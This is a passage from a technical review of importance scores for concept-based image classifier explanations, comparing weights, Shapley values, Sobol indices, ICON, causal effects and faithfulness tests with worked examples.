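Concept scores can also rise for a reason that has nothing to do with any particular concept. A standard model computes a score as the dot product of the concept's vector v and the image's feature vector a, which equals

score = ‖v‖ · ‖a‖ · cos θ

where ‖v‖ and ‖a‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. Only the angle measures how well the image matches the concept's direction. In an appendix, the auditors report that the product of the lengths explained 99.7% of the variance in a standard model's scores on CUB, and the angle 0.3%. Images with longer feature vectors also tended to have more concepts at extreme scores (a correlation of 0.575).

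Standardising the weights removes the effect of the length of v, which is the same for every image. The length of a varies between images and multiplies all of an image's scores. This can't change the order of contributions within one image when the baseline is zero, but it can make a concept appear to matter more in one image than in another that matches the concept equally well.

Despite the 99.7%, the scores can still reflect the concepts. Lengths are never negative, so in this formula the angle alone determines whether a score is above or below zero. When the auditors fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They conclude that the lengths carry information about the species. That is plausible, although the model was already much less accurate than usual, and a single feature vector of fixed length can't point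 towards many concepts at once.

### Are the top-ranked concepts in the picture?

The most direct check on an explanation is to see whether the concepts it lists are in the photograph. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, did this for a post-hoc bottleneck model trained on CUB, which identified 59.1% of birds correctly. Their existence metric is the share of an image's top-ranked concepts that its labels mark as present. They ranked the concepts in three ways, and the results for the single top concept were:

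| Ranking | All test images | Correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| By weight | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| By concept score | 84.3% | 85.4% |
| By weight times score | 49.3% | 55.4% |

Even when the model classified a bird correctly, the concept with the largest contribution was absent from the bird almost half the time. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". Of the top five concepts by contribution, 45.8% were present in correctly classified images, a smaller share than for the top concept alone.

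The high figure for concept scores doesn't justify using them as importance scores. A list that always began with a very common feature, such as black eyes, would do well on this test without explaining any decision. Aysel and colleagues also reject using the concept score alone, because the weight can greatly change its effect.

The low figure for contributions is also hard to interpret, because scores in a post-hoc model can be negative, and a negative score times a negative weight gives a positive contribution. If "white throat" had a negative weight for the redstart, a strongly negative score would correctly count the missing white throat as evidence for the species. The existence metric counts this as a failure, just as it does a false detection. Reporting the signs of the score and the weight would distinguish the two cases.

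Aysel and colleagues' location metric tests whether a concept's heatmap covers the right body part. When the heatmap's hottest region was limited to one-twelfth of the image, it contained the centre of the part for 13.3% of top concepts by contribution. When the region was expanded to half the image, the figure was 59.0%. Randomly placed regions of those sizes would contain the centre about 8% and 50% of the time, so the heatmaps located the parts only slightly better than chance. The heatmap for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covered the whole bird. The researchers had to match concepts to parts by hand, and they acknowledge that the heatmaps may not capture a concept's location perfectly. They describe all their metrics as sanity checks, which don't measure how useful an explanation is.

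### What the global metric says about weights

Aysel and colleagues' third metric evaluates the weights directly. For each concept, it measures the cosine similarity between the weights for all 200 species and the labels showing which species have the concept. A value of 1 means that the weights and labels are proportional. The results ranged from 0.64 for "solid tail pattern" to −0.63 for "black eye", and Aysel and colleagues interpret the many low and negative values as a sign that the explanations are unreliable. For most concepts, though, the weights matched the labels better than the average concept scores did.

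A low value doesn't show that the weights are wrong. Suppose there are three species and only the first two have black eyes, so the labels are (1, 1, 0). If the weights are (−1, −1, −2), their similarity to the labels is −0.58. Adding 2 to every weight gives (1, 1, 0) and a similarity of 1. In a softmax model this changes no prediction, so two models that behave identically can get scores of opposite sign. The black-eye concept is especially prone to this problem in CUB because nearly all the birds have black eyes. Subtracting the mean from the weights and from the labels before comparing them would solve it.

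Even a corrected version of the global metric would measure how closely the weights follow the association between concept and species. A model may reasonably give no weight to a concept that duplicates another, or a large weight to a suppressor. Both would lower the metric, although neither involves a faulty concept score.

In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) measure leakage with a metric called Irrelevant Concept Contribution, which is how much a decision relies on concepts irrelevant to it. They compare several architectures, training strategies and decision rules, and report that a model can match the best accuracy on common image datasets using only relevant concepts with positive contributions.

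That removes explanations such as a bird species supported by a concept it doesn't have. It can't alone rule out ungrounded scores, because "yellow belly" is relevant to a yellow-bellied species even if its score comes from the bird's head. Huang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Tapli and colleagues in which high accuracy persists with irrelevant concepts when the computation is linear. In post-hoc models, each concept score is a weighted sum of the network's activations, and so is the original logit. With as many independent concept vectors as activations, the final layer can therefore rebuild the original classifier exactly, whatever the concepts are called. Sparse weights make this harder, but accuracy alone can't show that the names are right.

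### The case for some leakage

Leakage often begins with too few concepts, which Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) identify as one of its causes in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They also note that training the final stage on predicted concept probabilities, rather than true concept labels, improves its class predictions but corrupts the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is therefore a mistake. If a model has to recognise reptiles and its concepts don't include "scales", the correct values of the other concepts may not be enough, and a model that uses only those values will make errors that an ordinary network would avoid. A concept set is complete if I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the image X adds almost no information about the class once the concepts are known. Real concept sets rarely meet this condition, since labels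 are expensive and nobody can list every useful concept in advance. Concept lists from language models don't solve the problem, because models that use these lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments on CUB, shortening the concept list did the most harm to models whose training limits leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it makes a model more accurate without preventing people from correcting its concepts, and claims that suitable training can make leakage benign. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models learn shortcuts, but treats this as a problem of neural networks in general. Espinosa Zarlenga also replies to critics who say that leakage makes models uninterpretable, fairly pointing out that a leak-free model can't fully explain the class either when important concepts are missing.

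Leakage can change what a weight describes, even when it improves accuracy. A leak-free model without a "scales" concept misclassifies some reptiles, but its weight on "four legs" describes legs. If information about scales leaks into the "four legs" score, the model becomes more accurate, but the same weight partly describes scales. The auditors accept that some leakage can be benign, but want its source identified before anyone credits the accuracy to the concepts. Using a separate predictor for the missing information makes this easier. Espinosa Zarlenga counts that as leakage too, but if the named scores stay fixed, as in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' hybrid, developers can report how much of each logit comes from the separate predictor.

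## Which other importance scores exist, and what does each measure?

Most importance scores other than the weight measure the logit, its variance or the model's accuracy after a change to a concept score, the set of concepts available to the model, or the image itself.

Some apparent alternatives reduce to the weight or the contribution. In their 2022 review, Yeh and colleagues describe a score that combines TCAV with integrated gradients. It multiplies the slope in the concept's direction by the distance from a baseline in that direction. In the last layer the slope is the weight w, so the result depends on the choice of baseline. The score is λw if the baseline subtracts the same amount λ of the concept from every image, and the average of weight times concept score if the baseline removes the concept completely.

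### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs after someone shuffles one concept's scores among the test inputs. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, define it as a ratio:

importance = loss with the concept's scores shuffled / original loss

A value of 1 means shuffling made no difference. In their scene classifier, the "airplane" concept had a value near 1 for bedrooms and a much higher one for airfields. They measure a concept's importance to the whole classifier with the ordinary loss over all classes, and its importance to one class with a loss that compares that class with all the others and gives both sides equal weight.

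The calculation needs concept scores and true class labels for a test set. It takes little compute, because each shuffle requires only another pass through the layers after the concepts, with no retraining.

In a linear model with a single output, such as a knee grade, the ratio has a simple form. Shuffling replaces a score c with a score c′ from another image, which changes the prediction by w(c′ − c). The average of (c′ − c)² is 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the weights minimise the squared error, the model's errors are uncorrelated with the concept scores, so the average loss rises by 2w²σ² and

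importance = 1 + 2w²σ² / original loss

In this case, permutation importance ranks concepts by the size of their standardised weights. Rescaling a score doesn't change the ranking, but correlation causes the same trouble as before. Take the duplicate concepts "yellow belly" and "yellow underparts" again, and suppose that their shared score has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the original loss is 1:

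| Weights (belly, underparts) | Shuffle belly | Shuffle underparts | Shuffle both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| (10, −8) | 51 | 33 | 3 |

All three models make the same predictions on real photographs. In the second model, shuffling one concept leaves the other intact, so each looks less important than the information they share. In the third, shuffling creates birds with yellow bellies but no yellow underparts. The training data contained no such birds, and the model's huge errors on them depend on weights that the data don't determine. Shuffling the two concepts as a group avoids both problems.

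Shuffling can also exaggerate the value of a suppressor concept. In the model that computes redness − 0.8 × lighting, shuffling the lighting scores cuts accuracy from 95% to 78%, which is lower than the 84% that redness achieves alone. This happens because the model now corrects each photograph's redness score with the lighting score from a different photograph.

Chen and colleagues avoid much of this because their training method makes the concept scores uncorrelated. They concede that this requirement may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky", which do occur together. Yeh and colleagues point out in their review that uncorrelated scores can still depend on one another non-linearly.

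Permutation importance measures whether a model's use of a concept affects its accuracy, not whether the concept affects its output. Suppose a model gives a large weight to a concept that is pure noise, unrelated to the class or the other concepts. Shuffling the concept changes individual predictions but not the expected loss, because it replaces one random number with another. The concept therefore gets a value of 1, even though the model uses it.

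### Shapley values and ConceptSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. A player's share is the amount that the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could arrive. With m concepts as the players, the value for concept i is

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

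where v(S) is the payoff for the set S and |S| is the number of concepts in it. The formula leaves the choice of payoff open, and different payoffs produce very different scores.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, use a payoff called the completeness score, which measures how well a set of concepts is enough to reproduce the model's accuracy. They call the result ConceptSHAP. To find the completeness of a set of concepts, they:

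1. Compute concept scores from the activations for each part of the input, setting low scores to zero.
2. Feed the scores into a small network that outputs activations, and pass these through the rest of the original model, which stays unchanged.
3. Train the small network to make the resulting class predictions as accurate as possible.
4. Compare the accuracy with the original model's:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

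A completeness of 0 means that predictions from the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they are as accurate as the original model's. For a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy.

Shapley values are the only scores that have all four of these properties: the values add up to the total payoff, interchangeable concepts get equal values, a concept that never adds anything gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of payoffs are the same weighted sum of the values for the individual payoffs. Yeh and colleagues use the last property to divide each concept's importance among the classes.

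Their exclusive-or example shows why it helps to consider sets of concepts. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of its concepts are present, and each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others. Predicting the output from all but one of the concepts is no better than guessing, so every incomplete set has a completeness of 0, and the full set has a completeness of 1. With three concepts, each gets a ConceptSHAP of 1/3. TCAV could miss them, because no concept pushes the output consistently in one direction.

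On the film reviews, Yeh and colleagues also tested the concepts by adding five short passages typical of a concept to the end of every test review. They recorded the model's average score, where a high score means a positive review. The average was 0.516 before they added any passages.

| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Average score after adding passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct criticism ("worst", "awful") | 0.280 | 0.103 |
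| 2. Milder negative wording ("not", "too") | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3. Comments on the plot | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4. Strong praise ("excellent", "perfect") | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Direct criticism changed the output far more than milder wording did, but had a lower ConceptSHAP. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that direct criticism doesn't identify. This is plausible, because ConceptSHAP measures what a concept adds to accuracy. (The four values add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, so they can't be exact.)

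ConceptSHAP mostly measures how much information a concept carries about the class, counting only information that the rest of the network can use. It is weak evidence of how the existing model weighs its concepts, because ConceptSHAP trains a small network that learns a new way to combine them. If two concepts are duplicates, either can replace the other, so they get equal values even if the original model used only one.

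The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the number of sets doubles with every concept and each set may need a newly trained network. Yeh and colleagues found 53 concepts in a set of animal photographs, which make about nine quadrillion sets. Anyone using that many concepts has to estimate the values from a sample.

### Shapley values for a single prediction

Shapley values can also divide up the logit for one image. The payoff v(S) is then the expected logit when we know only the scores in S. There are two common ways to fill in the unknown scores.

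The interventional version draws the unknown scores from the dataset without regard to the known ones. In a linear layer, each unknown score contributes its average, so

v(S) = b + Σ over concepts in S of wᵢcᵢ + Σ over the other concepts of wᵢc̄ᵢ

When concept i joins any set, wᵢc̄ᵢ becomes wᵢcᵢ and nothing else changes. The payoff rises by the same amount every time, and the average is

φᵢ = wᵢ(cᵢ − c̄ᵢ)

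This is the contribution measured from the mean. Computing it for a linear layer therefore requires only the weights, the scores and their means, without the computationally intensive averaging over sets.

The conditional version fills in the unknown scores with values that are likely given the known ones. If the concepts are independent, the known scores give no information about the others, and the result is again w(c − c̄). If the concepts are correlated, the two versions can give completely different results.

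Suppose a model has weights of 2 on "yellow belly" and 0 on "yellow underparts", and both concepts score 0.5 on one photograph and 0.2 on average. With b = 0, the payoffs are:

| Known scores | Interventional payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Belly | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Underparts | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The versions differ only in the third row. In the interventional version, the belly adds 0.6 whether it comes first or second, so it gets 0.6 and the underparts get 0. The conditional version uses the fact that the belly and underparts scores are always equal, so if we know one, we know the other. Whichever concept comes first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.3.

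Both sets of values are correct, but they measure different things. The interventional values show that the model ignores the underparts score. The conditional values measure how informative each score is about the model's output, and like the Haufe pattern, they stay the same if the weights are changed to (1, 1) or (10, −8). With weights (10, −8), the interventional values change to 3.0 and −2.4.

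The conditional version doesn't solve the suppressor problem. Knowing only the lighting score doesn't help us predict the output of redness − 0.8 × lighting, but the Shapley average also includes the case where we already know the redness score. In that case the lighting score does change the expected output, so lighting usually gets a nonzero value. The conditional version is also harder to calculate, because it requires estimating how the concepts depend on one another for every set.

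### Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each input. CRAFT, which extracts concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation, uses them to rank its concepts. According to Fel and colleagues, it multiplies each concept score by its own random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and records how the output varies. A concept's index is the average variance that remains when all the other masks are fixed, divided by the total variance.

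In a linear layer, the masked logit is

b + m₁w₁u₁ + m₂w₂u₂ + … + mₖwₖuₖ

where u is the concept score and m the mask. A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. The masks are independent, so the total variance is the sum of (wᵢuᵢ)²/12 over all concepts. If we fix every mask except the first, the remaining variance is (w₁u₁)²/12. The twelfths cancel, and concept i's index is

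Sᵢ = (wᵢuᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wⱼuⱼ)²

The contributions in the songbird example are 0.8, 1.5 and 0, and their squares are 0.64, 2.25 and 0. Dividing each square by their sum, 2.89, gives indices of 0.22 for yellow belly, 0.78 for feathers and 0 for webbed feet. Squaring exaggerates the difference, since feathers contribute only 65% of the logit.

The Sobol index also drops the contribution's sign. If the webbed-feet score were 1, its contribution would be −3.0 and its index would be 0.76, the highest of the three. A reader might think webbed feet were the main evidence for the songbird, when they are strong evidence against it. This is why Sobol indices don't appear in Fel and colleagues' theorem about deletion tests, which give better results when the largest positive contributions are removed first.

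The masks shrink scores towards zero, so adding a constant to a concept's scores changes its index, but rescaling them doesn't. The masks also don't account for correlation between concepts. For the duplicate concepts, the indices are 1 and 0 when the weights are (2, 0), but 0.61 and 0.39 when the weights are (10, −8).

In the last layer, the formula gives each concept's index directly, so there is no need to sample random masks. Sampling is more useful in earlier layers, where concepts can interact. For example, if the output is the product of two concept scores, neither has any effect without the other, and each has an index of 4/7. The indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the whole interaction. Fel and colleagues start their estimates from 32 sets of random masks. Schemes of this kind usually need 32 × (k + 2) runs per image for k concepts, or 864 runs for 25 concepts.

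Fel and colleagues also adapt a related score, HSIC. They switch concepts on and off at random and measure the statistical dependence between a concept's presence and the output. The result depends on the choice of a function called a kernel. With a linear kernel, the simplest choice, HSIC in the last layer, like the Sobol index, is proportional to the squared contribution, so both scores rank concepts in the same order.

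### Shares of variance and ICON

Another family of scores uses regression to find out how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains. These methods need activations and a set of images with concept labels, but not the model's weights. R² is the share of variance that a regression explains, and there are several ways to divide it among correlated concepts:

- Marginal R² uses one concept at a time and ignores the others.
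- Partial R² is the drop in R² when we remove one concept from a regression that includes all of them.
- Shapley R² averages the rise in R² when a concept joins, over all possible orders.

If two duplicate concepts fully determine the logit, each has a marginal R² of 1, a partial R² of 0, and a Shapley value of ½. Marginal R² therefore counts the shared information twice, and partial R² doesn't count it at all.

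In August 2026, a group of mainly German researchers proposed another solution. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measure the variance that a concept explains given the other concepts and the outcome, meaning the class or quantity that the model predicts. Their method assigns shared variance to the strongest concept:

1. Standardise the concept labels, the outcome and the layer's activations.
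2. Find the weighted sum of activations and the weighted sum of concepts and outcome that have the largest covariance with each other. This technique is called partial least squares. Remove both sums from the data and repeat until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
3. For each pair, predict the sum of activations from the concepts and the outcome, adding them to the regression one at a time. The variable with the largest weight in the pair goes first, and each later one gets only the extra variance it explains.
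4. Express the results as shares of the layer's total variance and add them up over all the pairs.

The shares of the concepts, the outcome and an unexplained remainder always add up to 1, which makes them comparable between layers. A large remainder means the list of concepts is incomplete or the layer encodes the concepts non-linearly. The method doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

### How well does ICON work?

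Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images of coloured shapes, where they controlled what caused what. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the images, and 60 of the other 85 were correlated with a concept that did. They calculated each concept's true importance from the share of a layer's variance that changed when they intervened on the concept. Then they trained 90 networks and compared ICON with seven methods: the three kinds of R², standardised regression coefficients, linear probes (which predict a concept from the activations), and two versions of TCAV.

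The table shows the typical error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement:

| Layer | ICON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One layer before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

ICON did much better in the hidden layers, mainly because it assigned less importance to irrelevant concepts. Raising an irrelevant concept's correlation with a relevant one from 0 to 0.6 multiplied its importance by 8 to 12 for linear probes, but by at most 1.2 for ICON. In the layer before the logit, ICON needed about 250 labelled images to reach its usual accuracy, while partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it.

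At the logit, however, ordinary partial R² was slightly better. This matters because the logit is usually what people want to explain in bottleneck models. The comparison also favours methods that measure shares of variance, since the true importance is a share of variance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of the probes and TCAV are partly due to this difference in scale.

In their second test, they trained ten networks on photographs of skin lesions, adding a fake microscope lens to a different proportion of the melanoma images for each network, from 0% to 90%. The networks learned to use the lens as a shortcut, which accounted for 7 percentage points of accuracy in the most affected one. At the logits, the lens's share of the importance ICON assigned to the concepts and classes rose from about 0% to 43% across the ten networks.

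Rane and colleagues then audited the network that had never seen the lens, using images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma increased from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers every time. The linear probe gave it up to 12%, and the two TCAV scores remained high. A similar test with a timestamp that no network had seen in training had the same result for ICON. These tests assume that a network can't respond to an artefact it never saw in training. That is reasonable but not certain, since an unfamiliar black border could still affect the output.

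A concept can also get a low ICON score because the variance it shares with the outcome is credited to the outcome. At a single logit, ICON amounts to ranking the concepts and the outcome by their correlation with the logit and adding them to a regression in that order. For the model that computes redness − 0.8 × lighting, with its own scores used as the labels, the outcome (species) comes first and explains 74% of the variance. Redness adds 10%, and lighting adds the remaining 17% (figures are rounded). Redness has the lowest share even though it is the only concept that separates the species. Without the outcome in the regression, redness would get 68% and lighting 32%.

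Rane and colleagues include the outcome deliberately, as a stand-in for real signals that aren't on the list of concepts. This makes sense when searching for unwanted shortcuts, but it makes ICON a poor guide to which concepts a bird classifier uses as evidence for a species. Including the outcome could also hide a shortcut that nearly coincides with the class. The skin-lesion test detected the shortcut, but in its audit images the correlation between lens and melanoma was only 0.30.

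ICON also did well on two real problems with brain scans. In a network that predicted binge drinking with 60.0% accuracy, it identified sex as the main concept behind the predictions. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a network that predicted age, ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age itself and under 1% to the other concepts together. A linear probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age, but two independent tests found no evidence that the network used sex. Only one of those tests was possible for employment status, and it found no evidence that the network used that concept. Rane and colleagues recommend follow-up tests like these because ICON only measures associations, without changing the model or the images.

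### The causal concept effect

The causal concept effect is the average change in a model's output when somebody adds a concept to the input. For a concept that is either present or absent, Yeh and colleagues give the definition as

effect = E[ f(x) | do(c = 1) ] − E[ f(x) | do(c = 0) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output for image x, E is the average, and "do" means setting the concept rather than selecting images that happen to have it.

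Yeh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model whose output depends only on whether an animal is black or white. Cats and dogs are equally common in the data, but nine in ten cats are white, while only one in ten dogs is. If the model outputs 1 for white animals and 0 for black ones, its average output is 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for dogs, a difference of 0.8. TCAV could wrongly indicate that the model uses the concept "cat". But turning each dog into a cat of the same colour wouldn't change the output, so the causal effect of "cat" is 0.

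The pictures are difficult to obtain. Researchers can produce them in an environment where they control every concept, such as software that draws the images, or with a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder trained to produce images with chosen concepts. However, a generator trained on the same photographs may also have learned that cats are usually white. If it changed the colour along with the animal and reproduced the proportions in the data, the estimated effect would be 0.8 again. The generator therefore has to be able to change one concept without changing the others, even when they occur together in the real data.

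In a bottleneck model with a linear final layer, the effect on the logit is

w₁ × (average change in c₁) + … + wₖ × (average change in cₖ)

Changing the image can change several concept scores, so the weight on the named concept is only one part of this sum. If painting a bird's belly yellow raises the scores for both "yellow belly" and "yellow underparts" by 0.5, the logit rises by 1 whether their weights are (2, 0), (1, 1) or (10, −8). For the redness model, the average effect of warmer light is zero.

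The causal concept effect can also reveal that a concept score doesn't measure the concept it is named after. If the model computes "yellow belly" from the bird's head, recoloring the belly in the image has no effect, however large the weight. Most of the other importance scores in this section can't detect this, because they start from the concept scores and never change the image. Blurring a body part is a crude version of the same experiment, but it can also remove other information.

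The average can be misleading if a concept raises the output for some images and lowers it for others, since the two effects may cancel. Despite its name, the causal concept effect measures a concept's effect on the model's output, not its effect on anything in the world.

### Comparing the scores

The table compares what these scores measure. Its last column is for a model with two identical concepts, weighted 2 and 0. None of the scores can show what would happen to the class itself if the concept changed in the world, because that takes evidence about the birds or patients as well as the model.

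| Score | Question it answers | Effect of rescaling or shifting a concept's scores | Two identical concepts, weights 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | How much does the output change per unit of score? | Rescaling changes it | 2 and 0 |
| Permutation importance | How much does the model's accuracy depend on the score? | None | Only the first matters |
| Interventional Shapley value | How much does the output change when the score moves from its mean to its present value? | None | Only the first matters |
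| Conditional Shapley value | What does the score tell us about the model's output? | None | Equal |
| ConceptSHAP | How much does the concept tell us about the class, in a form the network can use? | None, if the small network is retrained | Equal |
| Sobol index | How much does the output vary when the score shrinks towards zero? | Shifting changes it | Only the first matters |
| Partial R² | How much of the output's variance does only this concept explain? | None | Both zero |
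| ICON | How much variance does the concept explain beyond stronger concepts and the outcome? | None | One takes the shared credit, and the choice is arbitrary |
| Causal concept effect | How much does the output change when the concept changes in the image? | None | Equal, if the change affects both scores |

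## How are importance scores tested, and which do best?

Nobody knows the true importance of each concept in a real model, such as a network trained on photographs. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, call this the fundamental difficulty in judging any measure of faithfulness. In a simulation like Rane and colleagues', the researchers do know which concepts matter, because they wrote the rules that generate the images.

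Researchers test importance scores by checking consequences that should follow if the scores are right. Removing an important concept should change the output, a complete explanation should contain enough information to rebuild the output, and a useful explanation should help people predict what the model will do. These tests reflect different meanings of importance, so a score can do well on one and badly on another.

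### Deletion in a non-linear network

Fel and colleagues proved that, in a final linear layer, removing the concepts with the largest contributions first lowers the logit at least as fast as any other order. Contributions doing best in such a deletion test therefore isn't independent evidence that they are the right measure of importance.

In earlier layers the winner isn't certain, because the computation from the concepts to the logit is non-linear. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, ran deletion tests there on image networks whose concept contributions add up exactly to the logit at any layer. The networks consist of B-cos layers. A unit in such a layer has no constant term and computes

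output = (ŵ · x) × |cos θ|^(B − 1)

where x is the list of inputs, ŵ is the unit's weights scaled to length 1, θ is the angle between the two, and B controls how strongly the unit favours inputs that point in the same direction as its weights. For any particular input, the cosine factor is just a number. Multiplying it into the weights gives a new list w̃(x), and the output is the ordinary weighted sum w̃(x) · x. Several B-cos layers in a row also reduce to one weighted sum, but its weights hold for that input only.

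Between two of these layers, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder, also without constants. It converts the activations into 8,192 or 16,384 concept scores, most of them zero, and the rest of the network works only from activations rebuilt from these scores. The logit is then

logit = w̃₁(u)u₁ + w̃₂(u)u₂ + … + w̃ₖ(u)uₖ

where u is the list of concept scores and each term is one concept's contribution. (For images, each term is itself a sum over positions in the picture.) The autoencoder lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%.

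All classes share the same concepts, which helps explain mistakes. When one network misclassified a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts for a ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes' logits, while two other concepts each contributed to only one. A concept that adds equally to both logits can't explain why the network chose volleyball.

These contributions add up exactly, but a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a single unit has B = 2 and weights (0.6, 0.8), and the two concept scores are 3 and 4. The cosine is 1, so the output is 5 and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. Setting the second score to zero also changes the angle, so the output falls to 1.08, a drop of 3.92 instead of 3.2. Removing only the first concept lowers the output by 2.44, although its contribution is 1.8. A deletion test on this kind of network can therefore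 fail, so passing it is informative.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran the test on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with eight images each. They compared their contribution scores with saliency (the slope of the logit) and Sobol indices. They used every score to rank the same concepts in the same layer, so differences between methods of finding concepts couldn't affect the result. Removing concepts in order of contribution made both the logit and the network's overall accuracy fall faster than using either alternative. The advantage was larger in early layers than in late ones for both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50.

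The competing scores were fairly weak, though. Saliency leaves out how strongly a concept is present, and Sobol indices leave out the sign of its effect. The Sobol estimates were also rough because, with thousands of shared concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could use only four sets of random masks instead of CRAFT's 32. Even four sets required more than 32,000 runs per image. Slope times score, which takes little compute, would have been a stronger competitor because it includes both the sign of the effect and the concept score.

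In one early layer, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts turned out to be active on every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent the average activations, which the autoencoder needs to reconstruct anything, and see the collapse as a sign that their scores find the concepts with the most impact. The network can't work without these concepts, but a concept present in every image may do little to explain why the network classifies a particular image as a school bus. When the researchers repeated the test without allowing the removal of these concepts, the sharp drop disappeared and their contribution scores still did best.

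### Rebuilding the output

Kumar and Ahuja's test doesn't remove anything. They take the explanation of an unaltered image, use it to rebuild the model's output, and measure the error. The rule for rebuilding the output is called a surrogate, and theirs is linear:

ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁uᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂uᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖuᵢₖ

Here ŷᵢ is the rebuilt logit for class i, the u values are the concept scores the explanation uses for that class, and the α values are their claimed importances. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be this simple because it represents the calculation a reader has to do mentally. If the reader needs another neural network to get from the explanation to the prediction, they still don't know how the model reached that prediction.

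They measure two errors:

logit error = average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all images and classes

probability error = average over images of ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

where y and p are the model's logits and probabilities, and ŷ and p̂ are the surrogate's. The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that the surrogate gives to different classes than the model does. The two errors complement each other. If a surrogate raised every logit by 2, its logit error would be 2 but its probability error would be 0, because softmax ignores the shift. On the other hand, a surrogate can achieve a low probability error by getting the top class right and the other logits badly wrong.

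To check the measure itself, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of quality they knew in advance. The model was a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 object classes. The first explanation was the model's final layer, with one concept per class. Each concept was the direction of that class's weight vector, and its importance was the vector's length. The second kept these concepts but drew each importance at random between 0 and 1. The third also replaced the concepts with random directions.

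They compared their measure with an older one from ICE, a method that extracts concepts by non-negative factorisation. ICE's measure rebuilds the activations from the concept scores and passes the rebuilt activations through the model's original final layer.

| Explanation | Measure | Same top class as the model | Rank correlation of class outputs | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Linear surrogate | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
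| Random importances | Linear surrogate | 97.5% | 0.13 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | Linear surrogate | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.883 |
| Exact | ICE | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random importances | ICE | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random importances and concepts | ICE | 3.3% | 0.00 | 0.882 |

ICE's measure gives random importance scores a perfect result because it never uses the scores. A high value shows that a paper's concepts preserve the information in the activations, but not whether its importance scores are right.

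ConceptSHAP's measure, which trains a small network to rebuild the activations, also ignores the importances and did even worse. In one version, the rebuilt output matched the model's top class on 9.0% of images with the exact concepts and on 97.6% with random ones. The result evidently depended more on how the network's training went than on the quality of the explanation.

The linear surrogate passes the check, but the check is easier than it sounds because each class has only one concept, so random importances can't change the ranking of concepts within a class. Much of the error comes from scale. With random importances, the rebuilt logit for the true class was off by 83% on average, which suggests that numbers between 0 and 1 were usually much too small. Shrinking all the logits pushes the probabilities towards an even spread over the 101 classes. If a model gave its top class a probability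 of 0.89, an even spread would have an error of 0.88, close to the values in the table. The check shows that the measure responds to importances of the wrong size, but not that it would detect two concepts of the same class in the wrong order.

### Which score does the surrogate favour?

The linear surrogate multiplies each importance by a concept score, so it uses the importance as a weight. In a linear layer, the true weights therefore have zero error by construction, just as contributions score best on the deletion test by construction.

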